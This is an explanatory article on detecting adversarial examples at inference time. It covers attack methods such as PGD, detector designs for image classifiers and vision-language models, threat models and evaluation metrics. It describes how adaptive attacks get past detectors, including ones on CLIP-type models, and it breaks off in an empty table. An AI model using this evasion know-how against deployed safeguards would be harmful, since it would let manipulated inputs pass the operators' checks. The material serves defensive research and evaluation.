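# Detecting and rejecting adversarial examples at inference time, and how this differs from restoring them

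## What a detector does and how its success is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and return a label such as "truck" or "panda". Biggio et al. and Szegedy et al. demonstrated such attacks on neural networks in 2013. Many defences followed, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) reports that other researchers quickly refuted most of them. One family of defences uses a detector, which computes a score for each input and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. The system then refuses to label the flagged input instead of trying to label it correctly.

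### How an attacker makes an adversarial example

The usual illustration of an adversarial example starts with a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a pattern too faint to see, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The pattern changed the colour values by 0.007 on the network's input scale, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the picture with both percentages.

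Such small changes matter because there are so many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a single unit that adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the total by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs even if ε stays fixed. An image in CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs used in much of this research, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Shifting each of them by 8/255 of the brightness range changes the total about 96 times as much as shifting one typical value across the whole range. Random noise of the same strength has little effect because its effects on the total mostly cancel out.

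Researchers limit the attacker to a perturbation budget ε, measured with a norm. Under the L∞ norm, ε caps the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 of its 255 steps. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker can use an L2 budget for a few large changes or many small ones. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits of this kind match real attackers poorly, but defend them on the grounds that a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

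Finding the right pattern takes the same tool that trains the network. In training, gradient descent works out how each weight affects the error and nudges the weights to reduce it. An attacker leaves the weights alone and works out how each pixel affects the output, that is, whether brightening or darkening it makes a wrong label more likely. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, once. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a stronger refinement that takes many smaller steps and clips the result to stay within ε. The standard version today is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the update

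x_{i+1} = Π( x_i − α · ∇L(f, x_i, t) )

The classifier is f, t is the wrong label that the attacker wants, and L is a loss that is small when f outputs t. The step size is α, and Π projects the image back into the budget. An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses t, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Some attacks instead look for the smallest perturbation that works, so their results are reported as an average distance from the original image rather than as a success rate within a budget.

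### From score to label or refusal

For each input x, the classifier produces a label f(x) and the detector produces a score g(x), which is higher the more the input resembles an attack. If g(x) is below a threshold τ, the system returns the label. If g(x) exceeds τ, the system returns a rejection, written ⊥, instead. The detector may be a second neural network, a statistic computed from the classifier's internal activations, or an extra "adversarial" class inside the classifier. It may also use only the classifier's own confidence and reject inputs when that confidence is low.

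The defender usually chooses τ from clean data alone, so the threshold does not depend on which attacks the defender tried. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, hold back 15% of the training images, score them, and set the threshold for each predicted class at the 95th percentile of those scores. About 5% of clean inputs should therefore score above the threshold, and on fresh test images between 5.1% and 5.6% did. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) is stricter and allows the rejection of at most 1% of the clean inputs that the classifier gets right.

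After a detector rejects an input, the wider system can return nothing, pass the input to a person, log it for later study, or block the request or its sender. Some of these responses are much more burdensome than others, so the choice of response affects how many false flags an operator can tolerate.

### Classifying, rejecting and restoring

A defender can try to make the classifier give the right label despite the perturbation. The best-known method is adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error on fast-gradient-sign attacks from 89.4% to 17.9% this way, although its wrong predictions still had high confidence. The measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. A certified defence also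 provides a proof, for a given input, that no perturbation within the budget succeeds.

A system that rejects adversarial examples only has to avoid returning a wrong label, not recover what the picture originally showed. Most researchers have therefore considered detection easier. Tramèr (2022) disputes this with a proof in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (see "Why detection is nearly as hard as correct classification").

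Restoring, also called reconstruction or purification, means altering the suspect input to remove the perturbation and then classifying the result. A restoring system always gives an answer, which can be wrong. A simple version blurs the image slightly by replacing each pixel with the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that this blur undid 80% of weak attacks but gave no protection once the attacker treated it as one more layer of the network. A related aim is to reverse engineer the attack by estimating the perturbation, the original input or the attack method, whether or not a label is needed.

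### An attack need not look unusual

A separate line of research tries to recognise unusual inputs that no one has manipulated, such as a photograph of an animal that belongs to none of the classifier's categories. Methods for both problems compare a score with a threshold, and people often reuse scores from one problem in the other. But when no one has manipulated the input, there is no attacker searching for a way under the threshold. The right treatment may also differ. Carlini and colleagues note that some applications can refuse noisy inputs, while others may refuse adversarial ones but must still label those with ordinary noise.

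An adversarial example does not have to be atypical either. One detector that Carlini and Wagner examined estimates how densely the training images of the predicted class surround an input in the classifier's last hidden layer, and flags inputs in sparse regions. On CIFAR-10, it scored the adversarial image as *more* typical than its original 80% of the time, even though the attack did not try to fool the detector. Attacks that target the score do even better. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked three established scores: the classifier's top confidence, an "energy" computed from all its outputs, and a distance to each class's typical features. Depending on the dataset, between 97% and 100% of the successful attacks passed as clean.

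### What the attacker knows

A threat model states the attacker's goals, the changes the attacker may make, and what the attacker knows. For detectors, knowledge matters most. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of it:

- An unaware attacker ("zero-knowledge" in the literature) attacks the classifier and does not know that a detector is present.
- An attacker with limited knowledge knows the detection method and how the defender trained the detector, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
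- A fully informed attacker has the parameters of classifier and detector alike, and looks for an input that defeats both at once.

Each level of attacker knowledge has its own test. For the unaware attacker, the tester runs a strong attack on the unprotected classifier and counts how many of the results the detector flags. For the fully informed attacker, the tester runs gradient descent on a single loss that is low only when both the classifier gives the wrong label and the detector's score stays below the threshold. For the attacker with limited knowledge, the tester trains a substitute on other data, finds images that defeat it, and tries them on the real system, since adversarial examples often transfer between models. A limited attack should fail if a fully informed one does, and the other tests are hardly needed if an unaware attack succeeds.

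Passing a test in which the attacker is unaware of the detector proves very little. As *FADER* (2020) explains, such an attack may well end in the region of inputs that the detector rejects, because the search does nothing to avoid it. The defence then looks strong because the attacker does not know about the detector. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying the unaware attacker at all. They add that Carlini and Wagner used this test only to show that some detectors failed even there, and that the two regret not stating that purpose and discourage others from citing them in support of the test.

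Evaluations of a detector should follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. An adaptive attack is one designed against the whole defence, including the detector. Carlini and Wagner used adaptive attacks to get past all ten detectors they studied (see "How often detectors have been defeated"), and recent work such as *GraphRectify* (2026) includes such attacks in its evaluation.

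### Rates, curves and thresholds

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags, as defined in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026). The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags. "Positive" here means adversarial, as in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025). But *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* uses "positive" for correctly classified clean inputs, so its "99% true-positive rate" corresponds to what most other papers would report as a 1% false-positive rate.

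Neither the true-positive rate nor the false-positive rate is much use without the other, since a detector that flags every input has a true-positive rate of 100%. The detectors in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) catch at least 98.8% of attacks, but they also flag between 9% and 55% of clean inputs. Another detector in the same comparison flags every clean input. Accuracy alone is also misleading because it combines both kinds of error. Carlini and Wagner observe that a detector with 60% accuracy can be very useful if it never flags a clean input, or useless if it catches most attacks but also flags many natural images.

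Lowering the threshold raises both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. Plotting the first against the second at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it (AUC) summarises the curve in one number. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means the score separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Below 0.5, adversarial inputs tend to score lower than clean ones, which often happens when an attacker optimises against the score.

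The AUC averages over impractical thresholds, including those that reject half of all clean inputs. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend reporting, at a minimum, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. For example, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector has an AUC of 79.1% against an adaptive PGD attack on CIFAR-10, but it detects only 38.8% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5% and 21.5% at 1%.

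Two further measures count the attacks that evade the detector. The bypass rate is the share of attacks that the detector accepts, out of those that fool the classifier. For the same attacks and threshold, it equals 100% minus the true-positive rate. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) uses the success rate at a fixed false-positive rate, written SR@N. This is the share of all attempted attacks that both fool the classifier and evade the detector when the threshold is set to flag N% of clean inputs. The paper reports SR@5, because many earlier papers used a 5% false-positive rate, and SR@50 as an extreme upper bound.

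The bypass rate and the success rate divide by different totals. Suppose 600 of 1,000 attempts fool the classifier and the detector accepts 300 of those 600. The bypass rate is 50% (300 of 600), and the success rate is 30% (300 of 1,000). The success rate can therefore be low because the classifier is hard to fool or the attack is weak, even if the detector contributes little.

### Robust risk with detection

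All the measures so far depend on the particular attack that someone ran. The theoretical literature uses a definition that covers every possible attack within the budget. Tramèr builds it up in steps, for inputs x with true label y:

Risk: R(f) = E[ 1{ f(x) ≠ y } ]

Robust risk: R_adv(f) = E[ max over x̂ within ε of x of 1{ f(x̂) ≠ y } ]

Robust risk with detection: R_adv-det(f) = E[ max over x̂ within ε of x of 1{ f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ]

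E is the average over the data, 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, and f is the whole system, so its output may be ⊥. Plain risk is the error rate on clean inputs. Robust risk is the fraction of inputs for which at least one perturbation within the budget produces a wrong label. With detection, an input counts as an error unless the system labels the clean version correctly and either labels correctly or rejects every perturbed version. One minus this risk is the robust accuracy with detection.

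The condition f(x) ≠ y makes a rejected clean input count as an error, since ⊥ is not the right label. Without it, a system that rejected every input would score perfectly because it would never return a wrong label. The condition also makes the measure depend on the false-positive rate. If a classifier labels 93% of clean inputs correctly and its detector rejects 5% of clean inputs, the upper limit on robust accuracy with detection is between 88% and 93%, depending on how many of the rejected inputs the classifier would have labelled correctly.

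Researchers usually can't compute the maximum exactly for a large network. Their experiments find only some of the damaging perturbations, so the measured robust risk is a lower bound on the true risk, and a better attack can only raise the measured value.

The definition counts rejecting a clean input as a full error but doesn't penalize rejecting one after an invisible change to a single pixel. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) instead counts a rejection as an error whenever the perturbation is no larger than a fraction α of the budget, and plots the risk for α from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the result is Tramèr's measure. At α = 1 every rejection is an error, so the detector can lower the risk only by labelling inputs correctly. The curve is useful when small accidental disturbances are common and users expect an answer despite them.

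### When attacks are rare

None of these measures depends on how common attacks are, but the fraction of flagged inputs that are attacks does. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The detector correctly flags 95 attacks. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 benign inputs, or 49,995, so only about one flagged input in 527 is an attack.

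The general formula, which *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies to detectors of AI-generated images, gives the share of flags that are true, or precision, when a fraction π of inputs are attacks:

precision = π·TPR / ( π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR )

When attacks are this rare, the result depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. In the table, only that rate decreases, and the other numbers in the example stay the same.

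| False-positive rate | True flags per day | False flags per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

Even this is generous, because a stricter threshold normally lets more attacks through as well.

Axelsson (1999) brought the argument into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined an installation that produces a million log records a day, twenty of which are traces of intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% would be genuine, and he expected that nobody would respond to the alarms.

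Current detectors in neighbouring fields show the same collapse. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text for a language model). One detector's precision falls from 0.893 to 0.070 when the share of attacks among the inputs drops from 10% to 0.1%.

Operators seldom know what fraction of a service's inputs are adversarial, and an attacker can change that fraction quickly. Harmless inputs also vary in how closely they resemble attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector that flags 12% of ordinary harmless cases but 39% of harmless cases that are hard to tell from attacks. A false-positive rate measured on easy test data can therefore be far too low for real traffic.

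How much precision a detector needs depends on what happens when it flags an input. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which deals with fraud by synthetic voice and video, points out that many more false alarms can be acceptable when a flag triggers a call back before a large money transfer than when it blocks a routine call. It also suggests checking only at such high-value moments, when attacks make up a larger share of inputs.

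## Detectors that compare an input with clean data

Many detectors score inputs by comparing them with data the defender knows to be clean. Some compare pixels, others compare the classifier's internal activations, and a few compare a whole batch of inputs at once. They also differ in how much the defender must know about attacks beforehand. Those trained on examples of attacks may miss attacks made in another way, and those that use only clean data may flag anything unusual.

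### Training a detector on examples of attacks

The most direct approach is to train a classifier to detect adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner describe how Grosse and colleagues do this for a classifier with N classes. The defender trains an ordinary network, attacks every training image, labels all the attacked images N + 1, and trains a second network on the clean and attacked images together. The system rejects an input whenever N + 1 is the highest-scoring class, so it needs no separate threshold. Gong and colleagues keep the original classifier and train a separate network on the same kind of mixture to tell clean images from attacked ones. Its default cut-off is the point where it assigns equal probability to both.

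Carlini and Wagner rebuilt both detectors on MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Both caught nearly all attacks made with the fast gradient sign method or with JSMA, an attack that changes only a few pixels. When Carlini and Wagner trained the detectors on examples of their own stronger attack, Grosse's network flagged 98.5% of new examples and Gong's flagged 98%. Training on untargeted attacks was enough to catch targeted ones too. The attacker in these tests did not know about the detector. Even under that condition, the approach failed on CIFAR-10, where catching 70% of the attacks meant flagging 40% of the clean images. Neither group had claimed success on CIFAR-10. An attacker who knows about the detector defeats both designs on MNIST as well (see "How often detectors have been defeated").

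Other trained detectors use the classifier's activations as input instead of the pixels. Metzen and colleagues attach a small network to the classifier and train it to separate clean inputs from attacked ones. *DLA* (Sperl, Kao and colleagues, 2019) uses activations from the dense layers, in which every unit receives a signal from every unit of the previous layer. The defender generates attacks on the finished classifier, records the dense layers' activations for clean and attacked inputs, and trains a second network on them to detect attacks. The classifier does not change, so its accuracy stays the same.

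Sperl and colleagues report successful detection for images, text and audio, including attacks that were absent from the training data. They also ran adaptive attacks with full access to the system and concluded that it "cannot be easily bypassed". They expect the method to catch future attacks too, because the activation patterns looked similar across all the attack methods they tested. But an attack that also optimises against the alarm network may produce different activations, so this similarity is limited evidence about future attacks.

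### Keeping a detector when the classifier changes

A detector that reads activations stops working when the operator replaces the classifier, because the new network produces different activations for the same image. *GraphRectify* is designed to keep the detector working after such a change. Its detector averages the activations from several stages of the network over the image and converts each stage's average into a fixed-length vector, called a node. It then mixes the nodes according to their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Negative similarities count as zero, and each node gets extra weight on itself. With two nodes of similarity 0.5, for example, each node's new value draws 80% of its weight from itself and 20% from the other. A final network turns the mixed nodes into a score.

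To adapt to a new classifier, the defender freezes the mixing step and the final network, and trains only the conversion into nodes and a small correction network. During this adaptation, both classifiers process the same image, and the old classifier's nodes guide the correction of the new classifier's nodes, up to a fixed limit.

The experiments cover CIFAR-10, STL-10 (photographs of objects) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with three changes of classifier, five amounts of training data for the new classifier and four adaptive attacks. Overall, the transferred detector has a higher AUC than one that the defender trains from scratch on the new classifier. Although the method is meant to save data, training from scratch remains competitive when data are scarcest. A higher overall AUC does not establish that the detector is safe, since both detectors can be weak.

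### Counting suspicious features

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, a detector for vision-language models, which take images as well as text and answer in text. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild another model's activations from a large stock of features while using only a few of them at a time, in this case 64 out of 32,768. After training the autoencoder, the defender runs clean and attacked images through it and scores each feature i on each image x:

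score_i(x) = max over t of a_{i,t}(x) · log(1 + n_i(x))

Here a_{i,t} is the activation of feature i at image token t, and n_i is the number of tokens at which the feature is active. A token is the model's representation of one patch of the image. A feature therefore scores high if it responds strongly somewhere or weakly in many places. The defender subtracts each feature's average score on clean images from its average on attacked images and keeps the 256 features with the largest difference.

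For a new input, the detector counts how many of those 256 features are active at each token and averages the count over the image. The threshold is the 98th percentile of this average on 100 separate clean images, which sets a target false-positive rate of 2%. Attack examples are used to choose the features but not to set the threshold.

The experiments used the model Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, two collections of natural images, one of medical images, and three attacks. Each test had 100 clean and 100 attacked images. The best version averages the counts from three layers. When all the images came from the same collection, it caught 91% to 100% of the attacked images, and the reported precision implies that it flagged 0 to 5 of the 100 clean ones.

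The false-positive rate was much less stable when the images changed. The detector caught every FOA-Attack example in a set of natural images when its features and threshold came from medical images, but its precision was 81.9%, so it must have flagged about 22 of the 100 clean images, eleven times the target rate. The threshold was too low because clean natural images activated more of the selected features than clean medical images did.

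Detection also fell when the attack changed. On one dataset, features selected using the older SSA-CWA attack, from the layer that passes visual information to the language model, detected only 35% of examples from the newer M-Attack. Combining features from three layers raised this to 99%. However, the main results may somewhat overstate performance, because they include a transfer from natural to medical images that was also used in preliminary tests to guide the choice of layers.

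The paper reports no adaptive attack on SAEgis, in which an attacker would try to keep the 256 features inactive.

### Statistics of the pixels

Simpler detectors look for traces of the perturbation in the image itself. One uses principal component analysis, which ranks the directions, or components, along which a set of clean images varies, from most variation to least. In photographs, the leading components mostly describe broad areas of light and dark, and the late ones describe fine detail. The detector expresses a new image as one coefficient per component and compares the late coefficients with those of clean images. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial images put more weight on the late components, a difference that a classifier can use to separate them from clean images. Li and colleagues apply the same analysis to the outputs of the network's convolutional layers and pass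 the results through a series of classifiers.

Another method comes from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. Like an adversarial perturbation, a hidden message changes many pixels slightly. SPAM (subtractive pixel adjacency matrix) features use the differences between adjacent pixels, which are usually small in a photograph. Four neighbouring pixels with values 100, 101, 103 and 103 have differences of 1, 2 and 0. If an attack changes the pixels by +2, −2, +2 and −2, they become 102, 99, 105 and 101, and the differences become −3, 6 and −4, a change of 4 in each.

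SPAM caps large differences between neighbouring pixels at a fixed value, then counts how often each difference follows each other one across the image in several directions. A classifier trained on clean and attacked images uses these frequencies to decide whether an input is adversarial. Compression, resizing and camera noise also affect the frequencies, so the clean training images must have gone through the same processing as the inputs. The method also depends on the attack being rougher than the picture, but an attacker can choose a smoother pattern while keeping each change within the perturbation budget.

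### Density and distance in feature space

Two photographs of the same truck can differ in almost every pixel. A trained classifier maps them to similar activations, so many detectors measure distance there instead. Let z be the vector of activations for the input, z_1 to z_n the vectors for clean reference inputs, r_j the distance from z to its j-th nearest reference vector, and r_max the largest of the k nearest distances. Four common scores are:

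Nearest-neighbour distance: kNN(z) = (1/k) · Σ r_j

Local intrinsic dimensionality: LID(z) = −[ (1/k) · Σ log(r_j / r_max) ]⁻¹

Kernel density: KDE(z) = (1/n) · Σ K(z − z_j)

Mahalanobis distance: M(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ) )

The first two sums run over the k nearest neighbours and the third over all n reference vectors.

The kernel K is usually a Gaussian function, which is largest at zero and falls off with distance, so an input with many clean vectors nearby has a high density. Feinman and colleagues, who designed the density detector, combine its score with a measure of the network's uncertainty (see "Detectors that disturb the input or the model and watch the prediction") using logistic regression, a simple classifier that weighs the two scores.

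The Mahalanobis distance measures how far z is from the mean μ of the clean vectors, using their covariance matrix S to account for how much they vary in each direction. A shift of 3 units counts as 3 in a direction where clean vectors have a standard deviation of 1, but as 0.3 where the standard deviation is 10. Lee and colleagues model the vectors of each class separately, at several layers of the network.

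Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) depends on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the input. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius takes in about four times as many points, and in ten dimensions about a thousand times as many. In high dimensions, most of the k nearest neighbours are therefore almost as far away as the farthest one. Suppose a clean input has its four nearest neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. Dividing each distance by 4 and taking logarithms gives −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. Their average is −0.592, so the LID is 1/0.592, or about 1.7. For an attacked input with neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.118 and the LID is about 8.5. Doubling all four distances would double the nearest-neighbour distance but leave the LID unchanged. Ma and colleagues compute the LID at many layers and train a logistic regression on the results.

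Each of these scores relies on attacks ending up in sparse or distant regions. For kernel density, the CIFAR-10 result described earlier contradicts this, because the adversarial image usually lay in a denser region than its original.

### Distance scores for vision-language models

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies all four scores to models such as CLIP, which convert images and captions into vectors in a shared space so that a picture lies near its description. They find that these vectors vary strongly in a few directions and very little in the others, and they assume that clean vectors lie near a thin surface in the space. Their theorem assumes that clean vectors stay within a distance d of the surface and attacked vectors lie more than 3d from it. Under these conditions, an attacked vector is farther, on average, from a random clean vector than its original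 was. The argument behind the theorem models an attacker who moves the vector as far as possible from the clean distribution, and it gives no guarantee against one who fools the model while staying close to the surface.

For each input, the detector draws a random batch of 64 or 128 clean vectors for comparison. The experiments cover five image-classification datasets and two datasets for matching images with captions, and the attacks take ten steps with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues set the thresholds on 80% of a mixture of clean and attacked images and test them on the other 20%. They fix the true-positive rate at 95% and report the false-positive rate, the reverse of the usual practice. For a version of CLIP with a convolutional image network, the nearest-neighbour score had a false-positive rate of at most 1.6% on the classification datasets.

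The results were worse for ALBEF and TCL, two models that combine image and text in an additional network. Against an attack on ALBEF's combined representation, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUC of 51.9% on ImageNet and flagged 93.6% of clean images to catch 95% of the attacks. Against the same kind of attack on TCL, its AUCs were 33% and 34% on the two caption datasets. In these two tests, attacked images tended to lie closer to the clean reference data than clean images did. This is the opposite of what the theorem would suggest, even though the attacker was not trying to evade the detector. The nearest-neighbour score uses only the image network's output, while the LID detector also uses the combined representation and had AUCs of about 84% in the same two tests.

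In the adaptive test, the attacker knows the model, the scoring method and how the defender sets the threshold, but computes the score with a different batch of clean vectors from the detector's. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues chose this design to stop the attacker from exploiting the neighbours in one particular batch and to avoid misleading gradients. This attacker is weaker than a fully informed one, who would also have the detector's reference data. If the detector draws a new batch for every input, nobody can know the batch in advance, but the attacker could still average the score over many batches of their own and look for an image that passes against most of them.

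Even this restricted attack largely defeated the nearest-neighbour score. Its AUC fell from over 99% to between 60% and 74% for the two versions of CLIP. For ALBEF on the caption dataset Flickr30k, the attack on the image network reduced the AUC from nearly 100% to 51%, which is about chance.

The LID results are harder to interpret. One AUC fell from 99.4% to 31.6%, but five others rose, including one from 74.3% to 89.8%. An attacker who knows about a detector can always ignore it, so a well-optimised adaptive attack should not be easier to detect than an ordinary one. Part of the rise may come from a change in the detector, because the adaptive tests on ALBEF and TCL used reference batches of 32 instead of 64. The attack on CLIP also computed the LID from 20 neighbours, whereas the detector used 100. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that the detector remains effective under adaptive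 attacks, and report the same for a second attack that alternates between fooling the model and evading the detector. The nearest-neighbour figures do not support that conclusion, and the high LID figures are probably due at least partly to a weak attack.

### Testing a whole batch

Grosse and colleagues also proposed a statistical test on a set of inputs. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the difference between a clean distribution P and the distribution Q of the incoming inputs:

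MMD² = E[ κ(x, x′) + κ(y, y′) − 2κ(x, y) ]

The inputs x and x′ come from P, y and y′ come from Q, and the kernel κ measures how similar two inputs are. The MMD is large when inputs resemble others from their own set more than those from the other set.

The threshold comes from a permutation test. The defender pools the clean reference inputs with the incoming batch, splits the pool at random into two sets of the original sizes, and recomputes the statistic. The defender repeats this 100 times and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the results exceed. If the batch is clean, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, whatever the distribution of clean inputs.

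This guarantee applies only to the batch as a whole. An alarm means that the batch differs from the reference data, but it does not identify the inputs responsible, so the system cannot use it directly to decide which labels to withhold. However, the test can combine weak evidence from many inputs, none of which would look suspicious alone. It suits an operator who wants to slow requests from a suspicious account or start a more resource-intensive check.

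Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, argue that the MMD is a poor choice for small batches because it mainly registers a shift in the average, whereas attacks can change the spread of the activations without moving their average much. They replace it with two statistics. One is the variance discrepancy, the squared difference between the spread V of the clean activations and that of the batch, where

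V = E[ ℓ(z, z) ] − E[ ℓ(z, z′) ]

The Gaussian kernel they use for ℓ gives every vector a similarity of 1 to itself, so V is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs. If that average is 0.9 for clean inputs and 0.7 for the batch, the spreads are 0.1 and 0.3 and the discrepancy is 0.04.

The other statistic measures sensitivity to noise. The defender adds 200 random patterns of faint noise to each input and summarises the resulting variation in the activations as a covariance matrix. The MMD formula compares the matrices from the batch with those from clean inputs. USAD combines the two statistics, accounting for their correlation on clean data, and sets the threshold by permutation.

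On CIFAR-10, with a PGD attack of budget 4/255 and a false-alarm level of 5%, USAD flagged every batch of ten attacked images. The best of the MMD-based tests flagged 75% of these batches, and a version that uses a single kernel flagged 29%. Zhou and colleagues also tested ImageNet and four other attack methods, and USAD detected nearly all attacked batches of 50 images at budgets of 4/255 or more.

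An adaptive PGD attack that fools the classifier while lowering the detection statistic reduced detection to 81.8% for batches of ten. Detection was still 99.8% for batches of twenty and 100% for thirty or more. When the detector used the variance discrepancy alone, detection for batches of ten fell from 100% to 18.6%.

The attack was probably too weak to justify much confidence in these figures. It adds the two objectives without adjusting their relative weight, so one can dominate the other. Zhou and colleagues state that their iterative attacks take five steps, each one fifth of the budget. If the adaptive attack used the same settings, a pixel value that started unchanged could use the full budget only if all five steps went in the same direction.

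Results from a stronger attack in the paper's appendix support this suspicion. The attack adapts the method of Carlini and Wagner, runs for 200 steps, and includes a term for evading the detector. USAD flagged only 44.8% of batches of 50, and a recent detector that examines inputs one at a time caught none of the attacked images in the corresponding test. The 44.8% is not directly comparable with the PGD results, because this attack also keeps the perturbation as small as possible, and smaller perturbations are harder to detect even when the attacker ignores the detector. But it is a better indication of how USAD performs against an informed attacker than the 100% for batches of the same size in the PGD test.

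All these results are for batches that contain only attacked images. In another experiment, with a budget of 8/255 and no adaptive attacker, Zhou and colleagues mixed attacked images with clean ones. The table shows the share of mixed batches that USAD flagged, using 100 clean images as the reference.

| Attacked share of the batch | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
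| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |

Larger incoming batches improve detection only up to a limit set by the size of the reference set. By the paper's analysis, detecting an attack on half as large a share of the inputs requires about four times the effective sample size, which is nm/(n + m) for n reference inputs and m incoming ones. With n = 100, going from 50 to 1,000 incoming inputs raises the effective size only from 33 to 91, and no batch can raise it above 100, so the defender has to enlarge the reference set as well.

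Harmless changes in the data also raise the false-alarm rate. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs meant to resemble CIFAR-10, the noise statistic flagged 7.8% of clean batches at the nominal 5% level, and the variance discrepancy flagged 9.8%. Both statistics still separated these batches almost perfectly from PGD attacks, so a threshold that allows for small natural shifts would remove most of the false alarms.

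How the operator groups the inputs can matter more than the choice of statistic. Suppose the service from the earlier example, with 1,000,000 inputs and 100 attacks a day, tests random batches of 50. About 100 of its 20,000 batches would contain an attack, usually just one, or 2% of the batch. At the rates in the table, the test would flag about 5 of those batches and nearly 1,000 clean ones. If all 100 attacks came from one account and the operator tested each account's inputs separately, the attacks would fill two whole batches, and USAD would probably flag both if the attacker was unaware of the detector.

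## Detectors that disturb the input or the model and watch the prediction

Another group of detectors records the classifier's prediction for an input, disturbs the image or the network slightly, and runs the classifier again. If the predictions differ too much, the detector rejects the input. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) call this approach "prediction inconsistency" in *Feature Squeezing*.

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label, separated by decision boundaries. Most clean images lie well inside their region, so a small disturbance rarely changes their label. Many attacks look for the smallest perturbation that works, so they stop just past a boundary, where a small disturbance can push the image back. The perturbation is also a precise pattern that rounding or averaging the pixels can destroy.

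### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues argue that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers can exploit the excess. They remove some of this detail with three kinds of "squeezer". The first reduces colour depth by rounding each pixel value to one of a few levels. The second, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. The third, non-local means, finds similar patches elsewhere in the image and averages them.

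Rounding works especially well on handwritten digits, where one bit per pixel leaves only black and white. On a scale from 0 to 1, an attack that shifts a pixel by up to 0.3 cannot change its rounded value if the pixel started below 0.2 or at least at 0.8.

For a squeezer s, the score is the total change in the classifier's output probabilities p_i:

score(x) = Σ | p_i(x) − p_i(s(x)) |

The sum runs over all classes. The score ranges from 0 to 2 and equals twice the probability that moves between classes. With several squeezers, the detector uses the highest score. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of a set of clean images exceed it. For CIFAR-10 this gave a threshold of 1.1402, so the detector flags an image only if more than 57% of the probability moves.

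The table applies that threshold to a picture of a truck. The probabilities are invented, and the other seven classes receive almost none.

| Input | Truck, ship, frog | After squeezing | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
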